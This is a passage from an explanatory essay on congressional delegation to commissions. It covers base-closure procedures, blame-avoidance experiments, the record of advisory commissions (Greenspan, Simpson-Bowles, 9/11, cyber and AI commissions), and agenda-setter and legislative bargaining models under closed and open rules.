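The VA MISSION Act of 2018 copied the base-closure procedure most closely. It provided for a commission to review which hospitals and clinics the Department of Veterans Affairs should close, replace or build. Once the President had approved the commission's list, it would take effect unless Congress voted to reject it, as under the base-closure law. The Senate had to confirm the commissioners. Under the base-closure act of 1990, senators could vote on the commissioners before they saw a list, but the department published its proposed list in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed any of them. Senators therefore knew which facilities in their own states were at risk when they decided whether the commission should exist. In June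 a bipartisan group that included Jon Tester, chairman of the Veterans' Affairs Committee, announced that it would not support the nominees, and the process ended.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to limit the growth of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. If officials forecast that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the board would have to propose savings, which the government would carry out unless Congress passed a substitute that saved as much. Its proposals would have been harder to block than a base-closure list, which Congress could reject without finding the money elsewhere. But politicians did not agree on the board's purpose. Both parties had voted heavily for the base-closure commission, but the Affordable Care Act passed without any Republican votes, and many Democrats also came to dislike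 the board. No president nominated any members. If the board had failed to make a required proposal, the health secretary would have had to make it, giving the executive the kind of discretion that the base-closure law was meant to limit. Spending stayed below the level that would have required a proposal, so the board's powers were still untested when Congress repealed it in 2018.

The Public Buildings Reform Board, created in 2016 to recommend federal properties for sale, did get to work. Its task was narrow, like that of the base-closure commission, and most of its members did not need Senate confirmation. But its recommendations go to the White House budget office for approval, and Congress has no vote on them. The budget office approved 12 sales in January 2020. One was a National Archives building in Seattle, and the State of Washington and a group of tribes sued to stop it. A federal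 judge blocked the sale in February 2021, and the budget office withdrew its approval two months later. Senator Specter had earlier sued to get the Philadelphia shipyard off a base-closure list and lost. The budget office later rejected the board's entire next list.

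## Shifting blame by delegating decisions

Legislators may delegate a decision because a commission knows more than they do about air bases (expertise) or, as in the ten-district example, because they need to prevent anyone from backing out of a deal that benefits them all (commitment). They may also delegate to avoid blame. A legislator who knows which base should close, and could vote to close it, may still want voters to blame somebody else.

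In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to a "negativity bias" in voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The tactics he described include keeping a subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, and passing the buck, which means leaving the decision to someone else.

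Applied to base closures, the argument runs as follows:

1. Voters punish a loss more than they reward an equal gain.
2. They blame whoever visibly made the decision.
3. Delegation hides the legislators' part in it.
4. Legislators can therefore allow painful decisions that they would not make themselves.

For base closures, the argument does not really need the negativity bias, because the town that loses a base loses far more than any other district saves. The argument's other steps are harder to take for granted.

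### How Senator Gramm planned to lose a base

In May 1985 testimony that Brito quotes, Senator Phil Gramm described to a Senate subcommittee how delegation would let him lose a fight over a base closure and still get credit from voters. If a Texas base appeared on the list, the proposal he was defending would give him 60 days to protest. He would beg his colleagues to spare the base and warn them that the Russians were about to attack Texas from the south. Then he would lie down in front of the bulldozers, and a trusted aide would drag him clear. Texans would say, "You know, Phil Gramm got whipped, but it was like the Alamo."

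Gramm was joking, but he could get credit for fighting and losing only if voters believed that he could not have won. Under the 1977 law a competent member could usually save a base, so a member who lost one looked incompetent. A commission whose list Congress could hardly stop would let members fight closures as hard as they liked without keeping any bases open.

Brito's real-life example is Senator Specter, who lost his lawsuit over the Philadelphia shipyard and, according to Brito, won praise at home for trying. Brito's source weakens the example, because it is a newspaper article dated February 25, 1994, before Specter had argued and lost the case in the Supreme Court.

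### An experiment on delegation and punishment

Politicians usually have several motives, which makes it hard to tell how much blame matters. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) designed a laboratory game that removed the other motives. They put students in Zurich into groups of four: a leader, a deputy and two recipients. The leader could split 20 points equally, with 5 for each person, or unequally, with 9 each for the leader and the deputy and 1 for each recipient. The leader could also hand the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

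One randomly chosen recipient could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players. The deputy knew nothing that the leader didn't, and delegating did not commit the deputy to either split, so the leader had no reason to delegate for expertise or commitment.

In one variation, the leader could delegate only to a computerized die, and in another, the leader could not choose the unequal split directly. The table gives the average punishment when the group ended up with the unequal split.

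| Who chose the unequal split | Points taken from the leader | Points taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The deputy, after the leader delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the leader delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The deputy, when the leader could only split equally or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Leaders earned more on average by delegating. After punishment, a leader who chose the unequal split kept an average of 9 − 4.27 = 4.73 points, and one who chose the equal split kept about 4.8. Since 40 percent of deputies chose the unequal split, a leader who delegated could expect to keep 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93. Leaders seem to have anticipated this, since 56 percent delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17 percent when recipients could not.

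Recipients kept punishing mainly the deputy even when other students played the game ten times. The share of leaders who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

These results support the second step of the argument but suggest that the third is badly worded. Recipients saw every move, so delegation hid nothing. It protected leaders by giving recipients another person to blame. Delegating to a die, which left recipients with nobody else to blame, protected leaders much less.

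Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring responsibility as each person's share of the increase in the probability of the bad outcome. For the version in which leaders could not choose the unequal split themselves, a separate group of students guessed, on average, that 62 percent of leaders would delegate and 39 percent of deputies would then choose the unequal split. Before anyone moves, the probability of an unequal split is therefore 0.62 × 0.39, or about 0.24. Delegating raises it to 0.39, and the deputy's choosing it raises it to 1. The leader has added 0.15 and the deputy 0.61, so the leader bears about 20 percent of the responsibility. Across the one-shot games with punishment, this measure explained 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a measure based only on how unequal the outcome was and 29 percent for one based on the players' intentions.

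The same calculation suggests that a commission should protect legislators best when it closes only a small share of bases. Suppose nobody expects a base to close until Congress creates a commission, which then closes one base in ten. Creating the commission raises each base's chance of closure from zero to 10 percent, and the commission's choice of a base raises that base's chance to 100, so Congress bears a tenth of the responsibility. If Congress had told the commission to close nine bases in ten, it would bear nine-tenths. Real voters may not reason this way. Even in the laboratory version just described, leaders received about 35 percent of the punishment that fell on the two players, well above the predicted 20.

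The deputy gained 4 points by choosing the unequal split, so recipients may have been punishing greed. A base-closure commissioner gains no such benefit, so a town that loses its base may be less inclined to blame the commission and may go back to blaming Congress.

### Does delegation make hard decisions possible?

The experiment gives little support to the last step of the argument, because delegation barely changed how often groups ended up with the unequal split. When leaders had to choose for themselves and recipients could punish them, 38 percent of groups ended up with it. When leaders could delegate, 39 percent did, with leaders choosing it in 17 percent of groups and deputies in 22 percent. The samples were small (32 and 36 groups), and Bartling and Fischbacher mention an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which delegation did lead to more unfair outcomes.

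People can also use delegation to reach a hard decision when there is no blame to shift. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon gave each member of a nine-person group 100 tokens to keep or put into a common account. Each token in the account paid 0.15 tokens to every member. If all nine contributed everything, each ended up with 135 tokens, but a member who kept everything while the others contributed everything got 220. In earlier experiments of this kind, people usually ended up contributing very little.

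When each group elected one member per round to set everyone's contribution, contributions came close to the maximum. Groups mostly elected generous people and replaced anyone who exploited the position, although in some groups a bare majority free-rode on the others' contributions. In a second experiment, members could decide whether to submit to an elected person. Few did so without talking first, but when discussion was allowed, half the groups delegated.

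This is delegation as commitment, and it resembles Mayer's account of base closures as an escape from a collective dilemma. Either theory would predict the closures that followed the 1988 law, but blame avoidance better explains why members wanted a procedure that let them keep protesting.

### Surveys about public services

James, Jilke and colleagues (2015), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, tested delegation in a more political setting. They ran an online experiment with 1,000 people about poorly maintained streets in England. Some participants learned nothing about who was responsible for the streets. Others learned that local politicians managed the maintenance, had delegated it to a unit inside the government, or had hired a private firm to do it.

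Participants blamed politicians more when told that the politicians managed the work than when told nothing about who managed it. They blamed politicians less when a government unit was in charge than when the politicians were. Hiring a private firm did not reduce blame compared with either management by the politicians or no information.

Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross‐cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time, hiring a private firm did help politicians avoid blame. Delegation can evidently reduce blame, but the kind that works may vary from one place or study to another. These results may not apply directly to a base-closure commission, which is neither a city department nor a contractor. Voters would also hear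 about the commission's role from politicians with an interest in how voters understood it.

A politician who blames someone else may also look weak. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. Blaming others after a crisis is different from arranging in advance for them to decide, but a member of Congress who tells an angry town that the commission made the decision is also deflecting blame. Gramm's plan to protest loudly may have been safer.

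### What happened to members who lost bases

*Pork and Votes* (Hadwiger 1991) comes closest to a test on real voters. It followed the House members whose districts were hit hardest by the first commission, which had recommended closing or sharply reducing about 25 major bases.

These members had either not foreseen the danger or not minded it much. In one House vote on creating the commission, which its supporters won 223 to 186, they split 12 to 10. Once they knew which bases were on the list, they voted 15 to 9 to reject it, supplying about a third of the 43 votes for rejection.

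Several of the nine who accepted the list represented places with strong economies and other uses for the land. Some members who lost bases began planning for what would come next. Tom McMillen of Maryland backed a law to turn much of Fort Meade into a park and made it a central theme of his next campaign.

In the 1990 election, 20 of the affected members had opponents and 19 won, about the same rate as for incumbents nationally. Challengers seldom emphasized the closures. Hadwiger compared vote margins for incumbents who had faced a major-party opponent in both 1988 and 1990. Margins fell by about two percentage points more for those who had lost a base. Excluding members first elected in 1988, margins fell by an average of 5.25 points for the 18 who had lost a base and 3.76 points for the 234 who had not, a gap of about 1.5 points.

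Margins shrank for 15 of the 19 affected members in the comparison, or 79 percent, against 70 percent of the others. At the others' rate, about 13 of the 19 would have lost ground, so this is weak evidence of a small penalty. Hadwiger called his results preliminary. He had not accounted for campaign spending or challenger quality, and none of the bases had closed when people voted.

Voters may have punished members lightly because they blamed the commission, or because they cared less about bases than members feared. A larger study of the same election could not distinguish these explanations, because all these closures went through a commission. Hadwiger would have needed to include members who had recently lost major bases without a commission, but Congress had prevented such closures between 1977 and 1988.

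### Evasion or a limited grant of power

The law professor David Schoenbrod regards shifting blame as an evasion of responsibility. In *Power Without Responsibility* (1993), he argued that delegation lets members of Congress take credit for a law's benefits while an agency takes the blame for its burdens. The political scientist Morris Fiorina had made a similar point in 1982, writing that legislators "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for the consequences when they give an agency a general mandate to regulate (quoted in Bartling and Fischbacher).

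On this view, Gramm's story is a confession that he would vote for a procedure that made closures nearly unstoppable, then ask Texans for sympathy when it closed one of their bases. *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, a survey experiment with 2,277 people in Germany, suggests that politicians can keep some of the credit. Participants held the units that ran a service highly responsible whether it improved or declined. They held mayors less responsible overall, but more responsible for improvements than for declines.

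Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* recommends the tactic that Schoenbrod condemns. It lists passing the buck, often to a temporary commission, as one way out of stalemate, because commission members can make deals in private without having to defend their party's position. It also warns that every such strategy has limits and that stalemate is likely to remain common.

The political scientist Lawrence Becker found that Congress delegates narrowly and keeps control, which weakens the charge that it is evading responsibility. The base-closure laws fit his description. They limited each commission to one subject, let Congress reject its recommendations, and created no permanent body, so Congress could refuse further rounds.

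Schoenbrod and Becker could both be right about different laws, depending largely on what legislators settle before they delegate. If Congress promises clean air and leaves an agency to decide which factories must pay for it, members have avoided the part that people disagree about. In 1988 members voted on the record that surplus bases should close, and delegated only the choice of which ones. A voter who opposed closures on principle could find out which members had supported them.

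That record would not excuse the performance in front of the bulldozers, which invites voters to believe that their senator opposed a process he helped create. Gramm could instead have told Texans before the vote that he supported the commission even if they lost a base. Two of the House members Hadwiger studied, both planning to run for the Senate, thought a closure at home would help them make a similar case by showing that they put broader interests ahead of local ones.

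## Expert commissions whose advice became law, and those whose advice did not

In 1984 the Grace Commission, which President Reagan had set up to look for government waste, reported that closing obsolete military bases could save up to $2 billion a year. Brito recounts that its members blamed Congress for keeping the bases open, but the bases stayed open. Four years later another commission drew up a list of closures, which took effect because Congress did not reject it. The two commissions had very different powers, but opinion had also shifted in the meantime, so their powers may not fully explain the different outcomes.

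Most commissions, like the Grace Commission, can only give advice. The federal government has set up more than 200 since 1983, and neither Congress nor the President has to act on their recommendations, according to *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. A middle course is to guarantee a vote on a commission's plan. Senators tried to do this for the federal budget in 2010, partly because they admired an earlier commission that had supposedly rescued Social Security, the federal pension program, without a guaranteed vote.

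### What the Greenspan commission did

By 1981 Social Security's retirement fund was running out of money, and it might not be able to pay full pensions by mid-1983. President Reagan created a 15-member commission chaired by the economist Alan Greenspan. Reagan, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each chose five members. Congress passed a law to rescue the fund in 1983, and politicians have cited the commission ever since as proof that a bipartisan panel can settle disputes that Congress cannot.

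The commission deadlocked. In November 1982 its members agreed on how much money the program needed, but most Democrats wanted to raise it through taxes and most Republicans through lower benefits. In January a handful of commissioners began private talks with Reagan's aides. One of them, Robert Ball, kept the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill, informed, so the real bargaining was between O'Neill and Reagan. They agreed to bring forward tax increases, delay a cost-of-living rise and tax some pensioners' benefits. The full commission then endorsed the deal, 12 to 3.

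The deal left part of the long-term shortfall for Congress to close. House leaders allowed votes on two ways to do so, and members chose to raise the retirement age gradually to 67.

The commission still helped. Its members had agreed on the figures, which left less to argue about, and its endorsement let Reagan and O'Neill present their bargain as the work of a bipartisan panel. But this worked only because both leaders wanted a deal before the money ran out.

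### Two budget commissions in 2010

Senators Kent Conrad, a Democrat, and Judd Gregg, a Republican, proposed a task force of 18 people, nearly all of them sitting members of Congress. If 14 of the 18 agreed on a plan to reduce the deficit, Congress would have to vote on the plan without amendment, and passing it would require three-fifths of each chamber. Gregg compared the idea to the base-closure process. In January 2010 the Senate voted 53 to 46 in favor of creating the task force, seven votes short of the 60 required. Several Republicans who had sponsored the bill voted against it.

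In 1988 members of Congress could support base closures without knowing which districts would lose bases. In 2010 they could guess much more easily what the task force would propose. Any plan with 14 votes would need support from both parties, so it would almost certainly raise taxes and cut benefits. A senator who found either unacceptable had good reason to stop the task force before it met.

President Obama then created a similar commission by executive order, led by Erskine Bowles and Alan Simpson. A president cannot order Congress to vote, so the commission had only a promise from Democratic leaders to hold a vote if 14 of its 18 members backed its proposals, and only 11 did. The proposals won little support from lawmakers in either party, according to Tama's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion* in Good Authority. In 2012 the House rejected a budget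 modeled on the proposals by 382 to 38.

Greenspan's commissioners had also argued over taxes and benefits, but doing nothing in 1983 would soon have delayed pension payments, whereas in 2010 it changed little that voters would notice. A guaranteed vote would have brought the Simpson-Bowles plan to the floor, where it would probably have lost.

### Tama's 51 commissions

Famous commissions are a poor guide to how commissions usually fare, so the political scientist Jordan Tama analyzed all 51 commissions that reported on national-security issues between 1981 and 2006 in *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011). Each was a temporary, purely advisory panel that included at least one private citizen.

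Tama measured influence in two ways, according to reviews of his book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, 2012). He checked whether the government had adopted a commission's main proposals, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The lowest, 1.33, went to a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces.

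Commissions had more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them, or if their mandate was narrow. According to FDD, the government adopted on average about half the recommendations of executive commissions formed after a crisis, and about 31 percent when there had been no crisis. Tama also found that political standing mattered more than technical expertise, and that commissioners did better when they were unanimous and campaigned for their proposals afterwards.

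The commission on the September 11 attacks scored highest, at 4.61, although Congress had created it and its mandate was broad. Its ten members, five from each party, were former officials and politicians. They issued a unanimous report and kept lobbying, with private funding, after the commission formally closed. The House and Senate intelligence committees had already investigated the attacks, but their members split along party lines over who was to blame and could not agree on what to change. The crisis was the same for both inquiries, so this comparison is the best evidence that a commission can itself make a difference. But it is only one comparison, and the commission had the advantage of reporting during a presidential campaign.

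Congress weakened even this commission's main proposal, a single director in charge of the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon complained that a strong civilian director might neglect military operations, and Congress created the post without meaningful control over budgets and staff. Tama still counts the proposal as adopted. Under rules like those of the base-closure law, Congress would have had to accept the director with full powers or reject all of the commission's recommendations.

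A two-year limit can also miss later influence. In January 2001 the Hart-Rudman commission warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years. Tama (2011) recalls in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that the new administration largely ignored the report. The commission had also proposed a homeland security agency, and Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the idea after the attacks that September. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the next year.

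One of the reviewers, Loch Johnson, doubted the interview scores because some commissions had as few as two interviews. He pointed to a terrorism commission that scored 3.08 even though, by Tama's account, the government adopted none of its main proposals in the following year and a half. An intelligence commission that Johnson thought more influential scored 2.78. Johnson had worked for that commission, so he was not neutral, but a few interviews are weak evidence either way. Tama replied that officials' ratings captured quiet changes inside agencies that an outside researcher would miss.

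The political scientist Amy Zegart, however, had reviewed 12 commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 11 and found that little had come of them. She asked whether agencies had carried out the recommendations, which is a harder test than adoption. She also studied a period without a major crisis, so her results fit Tama's finding about crises fairly well. Neither study can show how much a commission adds, because Congress would probably pass some reforms after a crisis even without one.

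### Riding on the defense bill

Congress created two later commissions, one on cybersecurity and one on artificial intelligence, in its defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. Both had broad mandates and no crisis behind them, so Tama's findings would predict little success. Yet both quickly got proposals into law through a later defense authorization act.

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorizes spending for the Pentagon. Members of both parties usually support it and consider it must-pass legislation, as ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* explains. A member who gets a proposal into the text early therefore does not need a separate majority for it on the floor. Opponents would have to remove it by amendment or vote against the whole bill.

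The Cyberspace Solarium Commission prepared from the start to get its recommendations into law. Its staff turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Four of its 14 members sat in Congress, including Representative Jim Langevin, who chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, and Senator Angus King, who sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The commission was also lucky to report in March 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted lobbying, and members of Congress looking for material for the defense bill found its text ready to use. Nine months later the bill contained 22 of the commission's provisions by FDD's count, or 25 by Good Authority's.

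FDD advises future commissions to appoint members of Congress who chair the right committees, while Tama thinks the most effective commissioners are usually people who have left office. Both could be right. The September 11 commission had to agree on who was to blame, which is hard for politicians facing reelection. The cybersecurity commission could include sitting members because its subject was not partisan, and it needed their access to the bill.

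Adoption can also decline. In October 2025, FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) rated about 35 percent of the 82 recommendations (about 29) as fully implemented, down from 48 percent (about 39) a year earlier. Earlier that month, FDD had written that three-quarters were implemented, which can only be right if it includes partial measures. FDD houses the project that continues the commission's work, so it is not an independent evaluator.

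### The AI commission's record

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had 15 members, including executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission published recommendations every quarter instead of waiting for its final report in March 2021. According to its *First Quarter Recommendations*, it did this partly to fit Congress's authorization and budget timetable.

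Lawmakers put 19 of these early recommendations into the defense act for fiscal 2021, a former spokesperson for the commission told The Batch (*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*). They included testing recruits' computational thinking and teaching personnel departments to find AI specialists. The commission put the number at "over 19," according to ExecutiveGov (2021). The act became law before the final report came out, so neither figure shows what share of that report's recommendations was adopted. No one seems to have calculated an adoption rate, as was done for the cyber commission. The commission's former director, Yll Bajraktari, has said only that Congress passed "many" of its legislative proposals.

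In March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told two House subcommittees in their *Joint Written Testimony* that the commission's final recommendations were interlocking and would "work best when taken together." The recommendations included a technology council under the Vice President, $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026, and immigration reform. The commission spent its last months trying to get specific proposals into the next defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

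That route suits separable proposals better than a strategy whose parts depend on each other. The defense bill is a package, but the armed services committees choose what goes into it, so they can include the recruit testing and leave out the immigration reform. Still, most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, and the act for fiscal 2026 has 37 sections related to AI.

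| Commission | Mandate | Members | Crisis | Agreement at the start | Route into law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base closure, 1988 | Narrow | Outsiders, including former lawmakers | Large deficits, no fixed deadline | Some bases should close | Automatic unless Congress objected | Closures went ahead |
| Greenspan, 1981–83 | Narrow | Lawmakers and outsiders | Pension fund nearly empty | Keep paying pensions, but not how | Ordinary bill | Passed after separate talks |
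| September 11 | Broad | Former officials and politicians | Terrorist attacks | Prevent another attack | Ordinary bill | Main proposal passed in weaker form |
| Conrad-Gregg, 2010 | Broad | Nearly all lawmakers | Large deficits, no fixed deadline | Cut the deficit, but not how | Guaranteed vote | Senate blocked its creation |
| Simpson-Bowles, 2010 | Broad | Lawmakers and outsiders | Large deficits, no fixed deadline | Cut the deficit, but not how | Leaders' promise of a vote | Three votes short inside the commission |
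| Cybersecurity, 2019–20 | Broad | Lawmakers, officials and outsiders | None | Little partisan dispute | Annual defense bill | 22 provisions within nine months |
| AI, 2018–21 | Broad | Executives, academics and security experts | None | Stay ahead of China | Annual defense bill | 19 early recommendations |

### Commissions now before Congress

In 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act to prepare for AI's effects on work. Congressional leaders would choose ten lawmakers, who would appoint other members, including outside experts. The commission would cover subjects ranging from retraining workers to open-source models and electricity supply. It would have 13 months to produce "consensus legislative recommendations," according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*,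 which mentions no guaranteed vote on them. Tama did not test economic policy, but if his findings apply there, a commission this broad is unlikely to get much of its advice adopted unless a crisis occurs while it is working.

The *Sustainable Budget Act of 2025* would give a commission more force. Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced it in the U.S. House in January 2025. An 18-member commission would propose ways to balance the budget, excluding interest payments, within ten years. The President would turn its report into a bill that neither chamber could amend. If a House committee held the bill up, a majority of the House could remove it from the committee, and a final vote would follow within three legislative days.

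The proposal's Senate rules are weaker. Senators could not filibuster the decision to take up the bill, but nothing limits debate before the final vote, so 41 senators could probably still block the bill.

The President could also leave out any of the commission's recommendations, after consulting the relevant committees and explaining why. If Democrats on the commission accepted benefit cuts in return for higher taxes, a president who disliked the taxes could send Congress only the cuts, and the ban on amendments would stop members from adding the taxes back. Armey's first base-closure bill gave the Defense Secretary a similar choice.

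The commission would need 12 votes, including at least four from each party, to issue a report. Simpson-Bowles received 11 votes, so it would have missed even this lower threshold.

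## What a no-amendment rule does to the outcome

A ban on amendments stops legislators from pulling a package apart, but it also gives the drafter more control over its contents. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* that the amount of extra control depends heavily on what happens if the package fails (the reversion outcome).

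### One drafter, one vote

Suppose a legislature is choosing a level of spending between 0 and 10. Each member has a favorite level and prefers outcomes closer to it. The median member, who has as many colleagues wanting more as wanting less, wants 5. The drafter wants 9.

Under an open rule, a member can offer an amendment to set spending at 5, the median member's preferred level, whenever a bill proposes a different amount. If the drafter proposes 8, the median member and everyone who wants less than 5 will vote for the amendment. So once a bill is on the floor, spending ends up at 5, wherever it started.

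Under a closed rule, the median member must choose between the drafter's package and the reversion outcome. If the reversion outcome is 4, the median member will accept anything up to 6, because 4 and 6 are equally far from the 5 that member prefers. Members who want more than 5 also prefer 6 to 4, so the drafter proposes 6 and wins. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. If such a voter votes no, the drafter could propose slightly less than 6.) If the reversion outcome is 2, the drafter can get 8. If it is 0, the median member would accept up to 10, but the drafter proposes 9 because it wants no more than that.

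| If the package fails | Open rule | Closed rule | Median member's distance from 5 under the closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

The drafter can take more when the consequence of failure is worse. In the first two rows, the median member gets an outcome exactly as far from 5 as if the package had failed, so the drafter keeps the whole benefit of reaching an agreement.

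A drafter can also win by proposing no bill, as when spending already stands at 7 and a majority would accept only a cut. An open rule would then help the median member only if somebody else could bring a bill to the floor.

Romer and Rosenthal had in mind local referendums in which a school superintendent wants the largest budget voters will approve. Oregon school districts could raise a certain amount each year without asking voters, and state law tied that amount to each district's 1916 spending. A district that had spent little in 1916 might have almost nothing to fall back on if voters rejected its budget. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that such districts would now spend more than otherwise similar ones with a generous limit, and they were still developing a test of this when they published.

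Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to bills Congress was considering to eliminate waste, which would make agencies justify their programs from zero every five years. They thought this could backfire for a program that most members wanted to keep, because an agency that drafts its own budget can ask for more when the alternative is no funding.

Silent approval, which Congress used for base closures, can give the drafter still more. Suppose the members' favorite levels run evenly from 0 to 10, the reversion outcome is 4, and opponents need two-thirds of the votes to override a veto. The drafter then has to satisfy only the member whose favorite is about 6.7, two-thirds of the way up the scale, and that member will accept a level as high as about 9.3. The drafter gets 9, compared with 6 if the package needed a majority.

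### What the model leaves out

These results assume that the members differ along a single dimension, that they vote independently, and that the drafter knows what they want and cannot change the reversion outcome. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Real voters, for instance, may know existing policy much better than a new proposal and be unsure what the drafter wants. Lupia (1992) modeled referendums with such voters, who can take cues from endorsements they trust.

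Romer and Rosenthal also consider only one vote. On the line from 0 to 10, a second proposal would not help the drafter, because once the legislature has adopted 6, the median member will accept only a policy between 4 and 6. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) found a very different result when policies can vary in more ways.

Suppose a drafter and two other members, A and B, are dividing 10 million dollars, and A and B will get 5 million each if nothing passes. The drafter first proposes 4 million for herself and 6 million for A, who votes yes. That leaves B with nothing, so the drafter next proposes 9 million for herself and 1 million for B, who also votes yes. A and B look only one vote ahead here, but Ali and colleagues proved that even if members look further ahead, a drafter who can keep making proposals, adjusting each one to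 the result of the last vote, gets her favorite outcome from any starting point.

The number of votes is therefore an important part of a procedure's design. A base-closure commission could not come back the following month with a second list to exploit the outcome of the first.

### Dividing the money

In the last example the same person drafts every proposal. In a 1989 article on bargaining, the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn analyzed a legislature in which any member might draft the next one. Members divide a fixed sum by majority vote. If they reject a proposed division, the delay reduces the sum's value, and the legislature picks the next drafter at random.

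*Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods* (Volden and Wiseman 2007) sets out the result under a closed rule, which bars amendments. If there are *n* members and the money keeps a fraction δ of its value after each delay, the drafter offers δ/*n* of the money to each of just enough other members to form a majority and keeps the rest. With five members, 100 million dollars and δ = 0.8, a rejection leaves 80 million, of which each member can expect a fifth, or 16 million. The drafter therefore buys two votes for 16 million each, keeps 68 million and gives the other two members nothing.

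Members have bargaining power here only because they might get to draft the next proposal. If rejecting the first division meant that nobody got anything (δ = 0), members would accept an offer of nothing and the drafter would keep all 100 million. A final deadline therefore strengthens the drafter, as the reversion outcome of 0 did in the earlier example.

Under an open rule, another member can offer an amendment before the vote. A member who gets nothing from the drafter's proposal will propose a different division of the money, perhaps one that leaves out the drafter. To avoid this, the drafter has to give money to more members, or give them larger shares, and keep less. Baron and Ferejohn concluded that open rules spread benefits more evenly but can delay agreement, which makes the money worth less.

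Legislatures also spend money on things that benefit everyone. Volden and Wiseman added such shared goods to the model and found that a closed rule can divert money from them. Suppose each dollar spent on a shared good is worth 1 to each of the five members, while a dollar spent on a local project is worth 2 to the district that gets it and nothing to the others. Spending all 100 million on the shared good would produce 500 million in benefits. By Volden and Wiseman's formula, the drafter spends about 62 million on it and 38 million on a project at home, for total benefits of about 385 million. The others agree because the next drafter would do the same after a delay.

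If the value of a dollar spent on local projects falls to 1.5 for the district, the drafter spends even less on the shared good, about 55 million. The other members have less to gain from drafting the next proposal, so they accept less in this one. A broad desire for a public benefit can therefore make it easier for a drafter to fill a package with private benefits.

All of this assumes that members share the same values, are equally likely to draft the next proposal, and follow the same strategy in every round. These assumptions suit an appropriations bill better than a commission that submits one list and then disbands.

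### Rewarding the drafter for finding things out

So far the drafter has had no special knowledge. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a closed rule can benefit the whole chamber, because a committee that expects to keep some control over its bill has more reason to study the subject.

A simplified version of their argument uses the same line from 0 to 10. Suppose the current policy is 5, but nobody knows whether its effects will turn out 2 higher or 2 lower than intended, and both are equally likely. The median member wants an actual outcome of 5 but, without more information, will get 3 or 7. The drafter wants 6 and can do costly research to learn which way the error runs.

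Under an open rule, the drafter's research lets members correct the policy and get exactly 5. That outcome is 1 away from the drafter's preferred 6, compared with an average of 2 without the research. Under a closed rule, the drafter can write a bill that produces an outcome of 6, and members accept it because 6 is closer to 5 than either 3 or 7. The drafter therefore gains 1 from the research under the open rule and 2 under the closed rule.

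If the research costs the drafter 1.5, the drafter will do it only under the closed rule, and the median member gains too, because the outcome ends up 1 away from 5 instead of 2 away. If it costs less than 1, the drafter will do it under either rule, and the median member is better off with the open rule. If it costs more than 2, the drafter won't do it under either rule.

The argument also holds only if the drafter wants roughly what the chamber wants. The earlier drafter, who wants 9, could use the research to push the outcome to 7 every time. That is 2 away from the median member's preferred 5, which leaves the member no better off than with no research. The drafter also has to trust the legislature to keep its promise, because once the research is done, members would like to go back to an open rule and amend the bill.

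This argument defends closed rules for committees better than it defends them for a base-closure commission. Commissioners have staff to do the research, and a well-chosen commissioner has no home district to benefit, so Congress would have little need to offer them control over the result as an incentive.

### How an amendment could kill a bill

A closed rule may also help by stopping amendments that split a bill's supporters and cause it to fail. On the line from 0 to 10, such killer amendments cannot work if members simply vote for whichever option they prefer. An amendment that beats the bill there is closer to what the median member wants, so the amended bill will pass if the original could have. A killer amendment therefore usually has to bring in a second issue.

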